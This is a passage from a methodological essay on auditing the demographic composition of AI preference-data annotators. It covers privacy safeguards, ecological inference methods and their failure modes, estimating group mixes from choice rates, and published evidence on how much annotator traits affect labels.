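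This is a good argument for estimating composition, but a much weaker one for guessing individuals' traits. A classifier can reveal an exclusion only if it recognises the excluded group. The model in Zaman and Garimella's study correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over, so an auditor who used it to look for older annotators could wrongly conclude that a dataset had none. The auditor might be able to answer the same question from pool statistics, without labelling anyone. The argument also holds only if composition affects the behaviour of the model trained on the data, and Zhang and colleagues' training experiment suggests that sometimes it has little effect.

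Inferring individual annotators' traits is easiest to justify when the annotators cannot be contacted, no useful records survive, and the result could change a decision about the dataset. Some old Mechanical Turk datasets may meet these conditions, though the auditor would still need evidence that the classifier works on people similar to the annotators. A developer who could survey its current annotators does not have the same justification.

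### Safeguards in order

The auditor should first write down the trait, the purpose and the decision the estimate could change, then look for a less intrusive way to get the answer. The CJEU applied a similar test in the Lithuanian case. It objected to publishing relatives' names online partly because officials could instead file their declarations with the ethics commission, which would check them.

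Next, the auditor should decide which traits not to infer. Zaman and Garimella had recorded the caste of 212 Indian participants but kept it out of their experiments because automated caste classification could legitimise profiling and reinforce old hierarchies. They did infer religion and voting preference for the same people, which would be much harder to defend without consent. Most audits should also exclude sexual orientation, health, union membership and immigration status. People could lose their jobs or freedom if these traits were exposed, and an auditor can usually judge whether a dataset is representative without them. The list in Article 9 is not enough by itself, since it does not name caste or immigration status.

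The auditor should consult workers before running any analysis, while the workers can still change or stop the plan. The auditor could contact annotators through the platform or approach a worker organisation, and pay people for their time. Workers may know of dangers that an outsider would miss, such as a client that penalises people from a certain region. Agreement from a worker organisation is not individual consent, because its contacts do not speak for every annotator. If the auditor can reach the annotators, asking them for their traits is usually better than using a classifier.

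If the work goes ahead, the software should output only group totals, not a guess for each annotator ID. If the classifier is a language model, the auditor should run it on their own machines, because using a hosted service means sending annotators' words to another company. Zaman and Garimella used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which can be run locally because its weights are downloadable.

Published group counts need a minimum group size, chosen in advance. The GDPR sets no number, so this example uses ten. An auditor sorts 60 annotators into groups of 41, 16 and 3. If the total is public, leaving out the group of three does not conceal its size, since 60 − 41 − 16 = 3. Merging it with the group of 16 protects its members but also hides a group that may be badly under-represented. As a compromise, the auditor can round the two larger counts to the nearest five and publish 40 and 15. The true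 counts could then be anywhere from 38 to 42 and from 13 to 17, so a reader can tell only that the remaining group has between one and nine members.

Even figures for large groups can reveal what was inferred about individuals. If all 14 annotators from one country receive the same religious label, the published figure reveals the guess about each of them. If one person made 90% of a group's judgements, figures weighted by judgement mostly describe that person. If one annotator leaves the dataset between releases and the number labelled Muslim falls from 16 to 15, anyone who knows who left also knows how the classifier labelled them. The auditor should check for these cases before publishing and merge or withhold figures where necessary.

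Once the auditor has calculated and checked the group shares, they should delete the guesses about individual annotators, including copies in logs and backups. They can keep the code, the model settings and the measured error rates. Other researchers could then examine the method, but they would need their own legal basis to run it on the annotators again.

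## Inferring composition from pool and batch totals

An auditor who wants to avoid labelling individuals can work from totals. The auditor may know what share of a vendor's workers are women and want to estimate the share among one dataset's annotators. Or they may know the percentage of women in each batch of work and the percentage of annotators who preferred a refusal, and want to know whether women and men chose differently. Either way, the answer depends heavily on an assumption that the auditor cannot confirm from the totals.

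### From a vendor's pool to one dataset

Suppose a vendor has 20,000 workers, of whom 8,000 are women, and 1,000 of the 20,000 annotated a dataset. The annotators could all be women or all be men, so the pool figure alone doesn't rule out any gender mix. In general, if n annotators come from a pool of N workers with K women, the number of women among the annotators is at least max(0, n − (N − K)) and at most min(n, K). These limits narrow the range only when the annotators make up much of the pool. With 15,000 annotators, between 3,000 and 8,000 (20% to 53%) would be women, because the vendor has only 12,000 men and 8,000 women.

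If the vendor chose the 1,000 annotators at random, about 95% of possible draws would contain between 37% and 43% women. An auditor who reports 40% with a margin of three points is therefore assuming the selection was random, which there are many reasons to doubt.

Researchers often restrict who can take part. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), a test of how well AI models judge charts, used native English speakers aged 20 to 50 who had at least a bachelor's degree, an approval rate of 97% or more, and between 100 and 10,000 approved projects. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on annotating with help from a language model, used Prolific workers in the US or UK who had attended college and spoke English as a first language. Figures for a platform's whole pool would be a poor guide to either group. An auditor who knows the rules should look for the gender split among workers who meet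 them. Prolific also warns that if researchers add screening rules to a sample matched to the census, the results represent only the people who pass the screening.

Qualification tests remove more people. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of how image generators handle words with two meanings, 7,765 crowdworkers started the five training tasks, and the 6,477 who got at least three right moved on to an exam of 21 tasks. If 40% of the people who started were women, women could make up anywhere from 28% to 48% of those who reached the exam, depending on who failed.

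Developers may also select particular workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies align their language models, reports that Anthropic mainly hired Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "master" qualification for its HH dataset, and concentrated on the most prolific. It later added workers from Upwork, a freelancing site. More than 70% of the annotators had an undergraduate or master's degree. A survey of ordinary Turk workers might have given a very different figure, because the busiest workers on a platform may not resemble the rest.

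A dataset's language excludes some potential annotators even when nobody lists it as a requirement. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) found that all but one of the test sets it covered were in English only. Just 12 of the papers presenting them mentioned the language, and 15 gave criteria for choosing annotators.

Pay and timing affect who accepts the work. The Prolific workers in the annotation experiment earned $12 an hour, 1.6 times the US minimum wage, but people with better-paid options had little reason to take part. Timing matters because Prolific offers a study to some eligible workers first, then gives places to whoever claims them soonest. Prolific says in *How do I choose who takes my study?* that it cannot guarantee the demographics of a study without filters. The evidence on timing is mixed. Sehgal and colleagues' survey drew mostly British workers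 when they opened it in the British morning, but Lakkaraju, in *A study of daily sample composition on amazon mechanical turk*, found no significant demographic differences by posting time except in gender.

How people hear about the work can change who is in the pool. In July 2021 a TikTok video brought Prolific around 30,000 new workers, mostly women in their twenties, as Prolific's *We recently went viral on TikTok* describes. Before that, women had given about half of the platform's responses, according to comments by its co-founder Phelim Bradley in Futurism. At the peak, women were 75% of those taking surveys, according to i-D's *How one teen’s TikTok created a crisis for the paid survey industry*. An auditor who applied figures from June to a dataset collected in August could have underestimated the share of women by about 25 percentage points. Targeted invitations can have a similar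 effect on a single project. The 170 annotators for *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of Icelandic blog comments, were recruited mostly through selected Facebook groups, and about 65% of them had a degree.

Some pool figures come from surveys of workers who chose to respond. Pew Research Center noted that researchers had no practical way to sample from the full list of Mechanical Turk workers, so they posted paid surveys and counted whoever answered. An auditor who uses such a survey to estimate who annotated a dataset assumes that both the respondents and the annotators resembled the pool.

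Rather than assume random selection, an auditor can put limits on how uneven it was. If women in the pool were r times as likely as men to end up in the dataset, and p is women's share of the pool, then their expected share of the annotators is

rp / (rp + 1 − p)

With p at 40%, the estimated share of women is 25% if they were half as likely as men to take part and 57% if they were twice as likely. A range of 25–57% is much less precise than 40% plus or minus three points, but it is easier to defend.

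### What one batch can establish

Ecological inference means learning about individuals or subgroups from totals for larger groups. Researchers use it mostly to study elections. Officials publish the votes in each precinct and the census gives the precinct's racial make-up, but ballots are secret, so researchers have to infer how each racial group voted. Annotation data can have the same gap. For example, a vendor might report the gender split of each batch while the developer publishes only the percentage of votes for each answer.

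For one batch, write X for the share of women and T for the share of annotators who preferred a refusal. The auditor wants W, the share of women who preferred it, and M, the share of men who did. The four numbers always satisfy the accounting identity:

T = X·W + (1 − X)·M

Both totals must count the same thing. If X is a share of annotators but T is a share of judgements, the identity can fail when women and men did different amounts of work.

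There are two unknowns and one equation, so the identity cannot settle W and M. It does limit them. In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out the limits, which require no assumption about how people behave:

- Women: W is at least max(0, (T − (1 − X)) / X) and at most min(1, T / X).
- Men: M is at least max(0, (T − X) / (1 − X)) and at most min(1, T / (1 − X)).

Suppose a batch has 60 women and 40 men, and 70 of the 100 annotators preferred the refusal. If all 40 men preferred it, so did 30 women, or 50% of the women. If all 60 women preferred it, so did 10 men, or 25% of the men. The rate therefore lies between 50% and 100% for women and between 25% and 100% for men. Women could have been anywhere from 50 percentage points less likely than men to prefer the refusal to 75 points more likely.

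A batch total gives tighter bounds on the majority's preferences when the batch is lopsided. If 95% of the annotators were women and 70% of the batch preferred the refusal, then between 68% and 74% of the women preferred it, while the share of men who did could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### How regression can get the answer backwards

Also in 1953, the statistician Leo Goodman described how to estimate a single value by comparing many batches. Rearranging the identity gives T = M + (W − M)·X. If women's and men's rates were the same in every batch, a plot of T against X would be a straight line. Its height would be the men's rate at X = 0 and the women's rate at X = 1. The rates can vary between batches as long as that variation is unrelated to the batches' composition.

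The political scientist Gary King combined regression with the Duncan–Davis limits in 1997. For each batch, the identity restricts W and M to pairs on a single line. In the batch of 100, that line runs from 50% of women and 100% of men to 100% of women and 25% of men. King's model treats the pairs from all batches as draws from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%. It estimates that distribution from all the totals, then uses it to find the most plausible point on each batch's line. The model gives an estimate for every batch and never produces an impossible percentage. But *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) shows that it needs the same condition as Goodman's regression, that average rates do not change with composition.

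That condition can easily fail in annotation work. For example, if a developer sends out two batches of 100, the one on medical prompts may attract more women than the one on weapons.

| Batch | Share of women | Women preferring refusal | Men preferring refusal | All preferring refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons prompts | 40% | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| Medical prompts | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Both | 50% | 68% | 52% | 60% |

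Women preferred refusals more often than men did in both batches, and by 16 points overall. The auditor sees only the share of women and the last column. From one batch to the other, the share of women rises by 20 points and the preference for refusals falls by 16. Goodman's line through the two batches gives a rate of 100% for men and 20% for women, a gap of 80 points in the wrong direction. The error arises because the topic affected both who took part and how everyone chose. The auditor cannot detect it from the totals, which would be identical if every man and one woman in five had preferred refusals in both batches.

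Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, construct a similar reversal with two polling stations. They also explain that the usual check on a regression does not help, because least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with composition whether or not the true errors are.

More batches do not necessarily solve the problem. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, let each group's rate vary linearly with composition, so each group has a starting level and a slope, four numbers in all. Substituting these into the identity gives a quadratic in X, which has only three coefficients, so even unlimited data would leave one number undetermined.

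In the 1968 US presidential election, North Carolina counties with larger Black populations gave more votes to George Wallace, the most segregationist candidate. In a survey from the time, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. Kuriwaki and McCartan explain that White support for Wallace was higher in the parts of the state where more Black people lived. A naive regression would wrongly suggest that Black voters favoured him.

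### Controlling for what differs between batches

The obvious remedy is to compare batches on the same topic. Kuriwaki and McCartan set out when this works. Among batches with the same covariates, such as topic, language and date, the groups' average rates must be unrelated to the batches' composition and size. The regression then has a simple form. Writing Z for the covariates, the expected total is

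f(Z)·X + h(Z)·(1 − X)

where f and h are the expected rates for women and men. The total must be a straight-line function of the share of women once the covariates are fixed, so the auditor never has to decide whether to square X or take its logarithm. If f and h are themselves straight-line functions of the covariates, the procedure is:

1. Multiply each covariate by the share of women and by the share of men, and regress T on these products and the two shares.
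2. Predict T for each batch as if all its annotators were women, leaving its covariates unchanged.
3. Average the predictions, weighting each batch by its number of women, then do the same for men.

Composition must still vary between batches after controlling for the covariates. In the two-batch example, topic accounts for all the variation, so controlling for topic leaves nothing to compare. Gender is a difficult trait to study this way because it often varies little. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that estimates of gender gaps in elections are typically unstable because most places are close to half women. If every batch in a dataset is between 45% and 55% women, the auditor has to extend the line to ten times the range of the data, and a chance difference of one point across that range becomes an estimated gender gap of ten points.

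A single unusual batch can also dominate the estimate. When Kuriwaki and McCartan added one outlying precinct to 20 simulated ones, the regression estimate was more than 40 percentage points too high, although the true rate rose only from 51% to 53%. An annotation project with a few dozen batches would be vulnerable to the same problem.

They also tested the methods on 5.1 million North Carolina voters whose race and party registration are public. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54 points. Every method overestimated it, and King's model estimated 72 points. Covariates such as income, age and distance from a city reduced the error by six points but did not remove it. A model for several outcomes at once did worse when the researchers kept Libertarians, 0.6% of voters, as a separate category, and its estimate of Black Democratic registration was off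 by more than 40 points. A preference dataset with a rarely used "tie" option could cause the same problem.

McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) got better results in Miami. In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, they used totals from 1,759 precincts to estimate Republican registration by race. Without covariates, their estimates were nine points too high for White and Hispanic voters and below zero for Black and Asian voters. With 16 covariates and indicators for local areas, the error fell to two points for White voters and 0.4 points for Hispanic voters. They had an unusually good covariate, the share of Hispanic residents who are of Cuban origin, a group that leans Republican. An auditor might have nothing comparable for annotation batches.

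McCartan and Kuriwaki's simulations suggest that controlling for the right covariates matters more than the choice of method. Without covariates, the typical error was 5.4 points for Goodman's regression and 5.1 for King's model. Including them reduced the errors to 1.4 and 1.6 points. Their own estimator, which is designed to tolerate some mistakes in modelling the covariates, had an error of 1.3 points. The simulations used 500 units and were designed to satisfy the key assumption.

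With real data, nobody can be sure the covariates are sufficient. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a test, but it has limited power, and they mainly recommend asking how strong a missing variable would have to be to overturn the result. The possible bias depends on how much of the remaining variation in choices that variable explains and how closely it tracks composition. The auditor can compare the required strength with that of known covariates. If the missing variable would have to matter more than topic does to overturn the result, the estimate is fairly secure.

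### Assuming only a direction

In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) assume only the sign of a troublesome relationship, positive or negative, rather than assuming that it is exactly zero. They use totals from 3,115 US counties to estimate how far the Covid-19 vaccination rate among Republicans fell below the rate among everyone else.

| Assumption | Republican rate minus everyone else's, in points |
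|---|---|
| None (Duncan–Davis limits) | −77.4 to +52.8 |
| Each group's rate is unrelated to the county's make-up (Goodman) | −47.9 |
| No difference between the groups within a county | −5.5 |
| Within each group, rates are no higher in more Republican counties | −47.9 to +52.8 |
| Within a county, Republicans' rates are no higher | −77.4 to −5.5 |
| The last two relationships have the same sign, whichever it is | −47.9 to −5.5 |

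The last assumption makes the range 67% narrower than the Duncan–Davis limits and determines the direction of the gap. It is plausible for vaccination, because neighbours influence one another and local voters choose the officials who set health policy. Elzayn and colleagues checked it against health records for about 1.3 million registered voters, in which both relationships were negative.

This assumption is harder to justify for annotators, who may never meet the other people in their batch. In the weapons and medical example, women preferred refusals more often than men did within each batch, but both groups preferred them less often in the batch with more women, so the two relationships have opposite signs. An auditor who assumed the signs matched would conclude that women were between 3 and 80 points less likely than men to prefer refusals, when they were 16 points more likely.

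Elzayn and colleagues also give an exact formula for the error in Goodman's regression. The error is the average within-group covariance between a person's choice and their batch's composition, divided by the variance of composition across batches. In the example this is −0.0096 / 0.01, or −96 points, which is the estimate of −80 minus the true gap of +16. An auditor with individual records for even a few batches could estimate the sign of that covariance, though those batches might not be typical.

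Estimates from totals can also be biased when group membership only weakly predicts the outcome. Gnaldi and colleagues compared estimates from polling-station totals with individual records of who voted in a 2012 primary in Palermo. Sex and age were very poor predictors of turnout, and the estimates stayed biased even after the researchers controlled for the groups' relative sizes. Demographics may often be weak predictors in preference data too, because people in the same group disagree so much about which answers are better.

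### From group averages to individual annotators

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern in group totals also holds for individuals, as in the naive reading of the Wallace vote. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to the related mistake of treating each annotator as a typical member of a group. For example, White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that is not true of every White annotator. The researchers asked whether giving a model annotators' demographics helps it predict their individual labels.

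They used an existing dataset in which Americans had rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan for toxicity and reported their own demographics. Their sample had 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators on 22,360 comments. Each annotator had labelled at least 20 comments, and the average was about 22. The researchers reduced the five-point ratings to toxic or not toxic, then compared three models:

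- The baseline used RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to read each comment, with a separate output layer for each annotator.
- The demographic model added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or all people aged 25 to 34.
- The random model had the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled annotators between groups while keeping the group sizes the same.

The random model was an important control because extra layers add capacity, which might improve predictions even if the groups were meaningless.

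Orlikowski and colleagues tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time, on comments that the annotators had not labelled in the training data. They scored the models with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the toxic and non-toxic labels and has a maximum of 100. For women, the baseline scored 62.2, the demographic model 62.3 and the random model 62.4. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference was statistically significant for any of the four traits.

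Demographics may still be related to labels. The baseline had already learned from each annotator's own labels, which probably contained most of what their group could have revealed. Combinations of traits or comments aimed at the groups in question might also have helped. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can be a useful starting guess, and they did not test the models on annotators with no previous labels.

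## Inferring who the annotators were from the choices they made

Ecological inference uses each group's share of the annotators to estimate how the groups chose. An auditor can also reverse the calculation. If a documented dataset shows how often women and men each prefer a refusal, the auditor can look for the mix of women and men that would produce the overall rate in an undocumented dataset. This requires no annotator IDs or text written by annotators, so in principle it works even when a dataset contains only clicks. In practice, the groups often choose too similarly to estimate the mix, and something other than the mix can easily explain the overall rate.

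### Solving for the mix

Suppose every annotator belongs to group A or group B. In the documented dataset, members of A pick the longer of two answers at rate a and members of B at rate b. In the undocumented dataset, the overall rate is t. If s is the share of judgements that came from group A, the accounting identity used for batch totals becomes

t = s·a + (1 − s)·b

and therefore

s = (t − b) / (a − b)

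The answer is unique unless a and b are equal, in which case every mix gives the same total. The observed rate must also lie between a and b. An estimate well outside the range from 0% to 100% shows that the reference rates are wrong for this dataset, but an estimate within it doesn't show that they are right.

Suppose group A picks the longer answer 55% of the time and group B 50%, and the auditor observes 52% over 10,000 independent choices. Group A's estimated share is then 40%, because 52% is two-fifths of the way from 50% to 55%. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 10,000), about half a percentage point, so its 95% margin is about one point. Dividing by the five-point gap between the groups gives a margin of about 20 points for A's share, or an interval of about 20% to 60%. This interval treats the two groups' rates as exact. If the auditor had estimated each rate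 from another 10,000 independent choices, the interval would be about 16% to 64%.

To estimate the mix of three groups, the auditor needs at least two rates, such as how often annotators pick the longer answer and how often they declare a tie. For k groups, the auditor needs at least k − 1 rates. Even with enough rates, many different mixes fit the dataset's overall rates equally well if one group's rates equal a combination of the others', with weights adding up to one.

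Different groups of annotators can produce the same tie rate. In HUMAINE, an evaluation of 28 language models, participants aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons and those aged 55 or over in 12.5% (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). If only these two groups had annotated a dataset with 11% ties, the older group would have made 1.3/2.8, or 46%, of the comparisons. But people aged 35 to 54 had a tie rate somewhere in between, so a dataset annotated entirely by middle-aged people could have much the same tie rate.

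### When the reference rates do not carry over

The method relies on transport, the assumption that response patterns measured in one dataset also hold in another. Suppose the undocumented project's instructions encouraged thorough answers, which raised both groups' preference for longer answers by two points, to 57% and 52%. The observed rate of 52% then means that the true share of A is 0%, which is outside the auditor's interval of 20% to 60%. Collecting more choices would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

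If both rates shift by d, the estimate moves by d / (a − b). The table shows how much the move depends on the gap between the groups when the rates are near 50%.

| Gap between the groups' rates | 95% margin from 10,000 independent choices | Error if both rates are two points higher than assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | ±20 points | 40 points |
| 12 points | ±8 points | 17 points |
| 20 points | ±5 points | 10 points |
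| 33 points | ±3 points | 6 points |

In every row, a two-point shift distorts the estimate more than sampling error does, and two points is a small shift. Participants in HUMAINE declared a tie about 10% of the time when judging which model was better overall, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Changing the question moved the rate by 55 points, about 20 times the difference between the youngest and oldest participants. An auditor who applied one question's rates to the other would get an impossible share and notice the mistake, but might not notice a wording change that shifted the rate by two points.

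Comparing two kinds of prompt within the same dataset can remove some shifts. Suppose group A picks the longer answer 55% of the time on factual prompts and 45% on personal ones, while group B picks it 50% of the time on both. The difference between prompt types is ten points for A and zero for B, so an observed difference of four points implies a 40% share for A. An instruction that raised every rate by two points would not change these differences. The auditor still has to assume that the instruction affected both kinds of prompt equally, which is doubtful if it asked for thorough explanations of facts.

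### Repeated choices by the same people

The 10,000 choices in the example were independent, but annotators usually make many choices each. The median in Community Alignment was 67 comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues report. Someone who likes long answers will keep picking them, so their 67 choices contain less information about their group than single choices from 67 people would. If each annotator makes m choices, and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person, then n choices are worth about

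n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. At 67 choices each, 10,000 choices come from roughly 149 people. With a correlation of only 0.05, they are worth about 2,300 independent choices, and the interval for A's share runs from 0% to 81%. More work from the same people would barely help. However many choices they made, 149 people could never provide the equivalent of more than about 3,000 independent ones.

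The real correlation could be higher. In *iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025), 291 people in the UK rated how strongly they reacted to news posts on Facebook. Differences between posts explained 13.1% of the variation in these ratings, and adding the annotator's identity raised this to 31.7%. The increase of 18.6 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between one person's ratings of different posts. At that level, the 10,000 choices would give only as much information as about 750 independent ones, and the interval for the share would run from 0% to 100%. Choices between AI answers may be less correlated than this, because people also differ in how they use a seven-point scale, which affects ratings but not choices.

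### How much of the variation demographics explain

The usual measure of how strongly judgements depend on annotators' traits is the share of variance the traits explain, which is 0% if they don't help predict the judgements and 100% if they determine them. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated this share for ten datasets of subjective judgements, such as ratings of toxicity, politeness and irony. Their persona variables always included demographics and sometimes attitudes or habits, and they accounted separately for differences between the texts. They give a range of 1.4% to 10.6%, although their table also contains a figure of 0.5% for one dataset of volunteers' moral judgements. The same kind of variables explained 71.9% of the variance in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election.

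None of the ten datasets involved choosing between AI answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to preference data. They are also less discouraging for estimating a mix than they look. If two groups are the same size and together choose an option about half the time, the gap between their rates is the square root of the share of variance explained. A share of 1.4% corresponds to a gap of 12 points, and 10.6% to 33 points. The five-point gap in the worked example explains about 0.25% of the variance. But Hu and Collier's figures cover all the persona variables together, so the gap for any one trait would usually be smaller.

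Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, estimate how ratings differ by individual trait. For their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited Americans through Prolific, matched to the US population on sex, age and race. In two of its tasks, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were and 506 rated how polite emails were, both on a 1 to 5 scale. The table gives differences in average rating after adjusting for the item and the other traits.

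| Annotators | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.41 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Women | Men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

The mixture formula works for average ratings as well as for choice rates. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did. In a dataset with only these two groups, if new instructions raised everyone's ratings by 0.1 points, the estimated Black share would rise by about 35 percentage points. Ratings would be nearly useless for estimating the gender split, since women and men differed by 0.02 points on offensiveness and 0.04 on politeness.

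Even the larger differences may not be reliable. Each participant rated 50 items, but Pei and Jurgens' regression allowed only for differences between items, not for one person being consistently harsher than another. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the offensiveness ratings, allowing for differences between annotators, and found that no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. Its method also pulls small, uncertain effects towards zero, which may account for part of the change in results. An auditor should still hesitate to use POPQUORN's differences as reference rates, because a few unusually lenient Hispanic participants could have produced much of the largest difference.

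Pei and Jurgens also used ratings to infer who had annotated a dataset. The Reddit comments they used came from Ruddit, a dataset that already had offensiveness scores. White participants' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and for Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens concluded that Ruddit's annotators were more likely to have been White.

The different sizes of the groups could explain this result. Comments received 8.7 ratings on average, and in a sample matched to the US population, perhaps six of those came from White participants and one from a Black participant. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Given the agreement of 0.29 between Pei and Jurgens' annotators, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory implies that going from six ratings to one would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, even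 if Black and White participants had identical views. Comparing equal numbers of ratings from each group would have avoided the problem.

Language models have not predicted ratings from demographics much better than regression has. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings on five tasks, including the two from POPQUORN. They used 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators and gave the model the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an annotator ID. When the training data included other ratings by the same annotators, demographics improved the predictions and IDs improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference.

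The gains from demographics came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits. If a dataset has only one Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID would, and the model can learn her habits. The annotators of an undocumented dataset are all new to the auditor, so this advantage would disappear. The result doesn't rule out small differences between group averages, because a small difference rarely changes which rating is most likely for an individual.

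### Predicting an annotator's traits

Guessing the traits of individual annotators is harder than estimating the mix. Suppose two groups are equally large, and group A picks the longer answer 55% of the time while group B picks it 50% of the time. Seeing an annotator pick the longer answer once raises the probability that they belong to A from 50% to 52.4%. After 67 choices, the best possible guess would be right about 66% of the time if all members of a group behaved alike. If personal taste created a correlation of 0.05 between one person's choices, the best guess would be right only about 58% of the time.

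In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the traits of people who had rated the toxicity of online comments. Their best results came from survey answers about which sites the annotators used, whether they had seen toxic content and what they thought of technology. The table compares these results with those from always guessing the most common category.

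| Trait | From survey answers | From survey answers and the comments rated | Always guessing the most common category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Gender | 63% | 60% | 52% |
| Importance of religion | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| LGBT status | 38% | 34% | 81% |
| Education | 57% | 52% | 52% |
| Political stance | 48% | 44% | 40% |

The large improvement for race is relative to an implausible baseline of 9%. If the most common group made up only 9% of annotators, there would have to be at least 11 racial groups of similar size. If half the annotators were White, always guessing White would have beaten the model. The improvement for gender, 11 points above the baseline, is more believable. For LGBT status, the model did far worse than assuming that nobody was LGBT.

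An auditor would probably do worse than these results suggest, because a preference dataset rarely comes with a survey of its annotators' browsing habits. Adding the text of the comments to the survey answers made every prediction less accurate. Jaggi and colleagues also examined the numerical profiles that one of their models had learned for each annotator while predicting ratings. These profiles did not separate cleanly by demographic group.

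### Looking for individual preferences in preference data

The evidence so far comes mostly from ratings of toxicity, politeness and similar qualities. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for individual differences in people's choices between AI answers, using the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. Their model scores each answer in two parts, one for preferences that everyone shares and one for how a particular person departs from them. If the personal part captures a real difference, it should help predict that person's other choices.

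The personal part of the model did not reliably improve accuracy in either dataset. For 200 English-speaking annotators in Community Alignment, it changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy did not improve even for the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs of answers each. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the personal part to new annotators using only five pairs, accuracy fell by 1.2 points because the model was fitting noise.

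This result could mean that the method cannot detect personal preferences at all, so the researchers tested it twice on preferences they had planted. In a simulated dataset of 60 users with sharply different tastes, a user's own profile predicted their choices 40 points more accurately than another user's profile did. The researchers then took the real answers in PRISM, split the users into two groups and altered the data so that the groups had opposite preferences, which raised accuracy from 54% to about 83%.

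The checks show that the method can find strong preferences with the amount of data available, but it might miss weaker ones, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge. They also represented the answers with only one reward model. The result concerns individuals, so an auditor who pools thousands of choices from women and thousands from men could still detect an average difference too small to see in any one person's record.

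Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did find a small individual signal in Community Alignment by looking at a much narrower preference, for bulleted lists or paragraphs. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting for each person's preference, learned from up to 16 of their conversations, raised a standard measure of predictive accuracy by up to 1.1%. Layout may therefore be one of the few preferences consistent enough to distinguish annotators in this dataset, but it is not an obvious clue to anyone's age or ethnicity.

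Earlier reports of much larger gains from personalisation need checking. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for one such method stored preferred answers as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. Fixing the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. An auditor who trains a model on two datasets with different file formats could similarly mistake a formatting difference for a demographic one.

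### Items on which groups differ more

Averages over a whole dataset can hide large differences on particular items. In HUMAINE, a Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Across all 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. This is the best evidence here that age affects preferences between AI answers, and it comes from 23,404 people.

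But ranks can exaggerate differences. Petrova and colleagues could not reliably distinguish many of the lower-ranked models, so a small change in votes could move a model several places. An auditor would need the underlying choice rates, and some of those would be very imprecise. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed HUMAINE votes on 15 of the models and reports that the ethnic group with the fewest votes cast 1,392. That is an average of about 13 votes for each of the 105 pairs of models, and a rate estimated from 13 votes has a margin of error of roughly 27 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues also work for Prolific, which sells demographically matched samples and benefits if demographics matter.

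The content of an item can also matter more to some groups than others. Maurer and colleagues found no overall effect of age on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, but hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. They also describe earlier work by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but African American English as more toxic. If an auditor averaged ratings across both kinds of item, these political differences could cancel out.

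Selecting items on which the groups disagree greatly reduces the number of choices needed, which falls with the square of the gap. About 625 independent choices on items with a 20-point gap give as precise an estimate as 10,000 on items with a five-point gap. If both groups' rates shift by two points, the resulting error is a quarter as large with the 20-point gap. The auditor should select the items using only the documented dataset and confirm the gaps on people whose choices were not used in the selection. Otherwise, the items that look best will include many whose gaps arose by chance.

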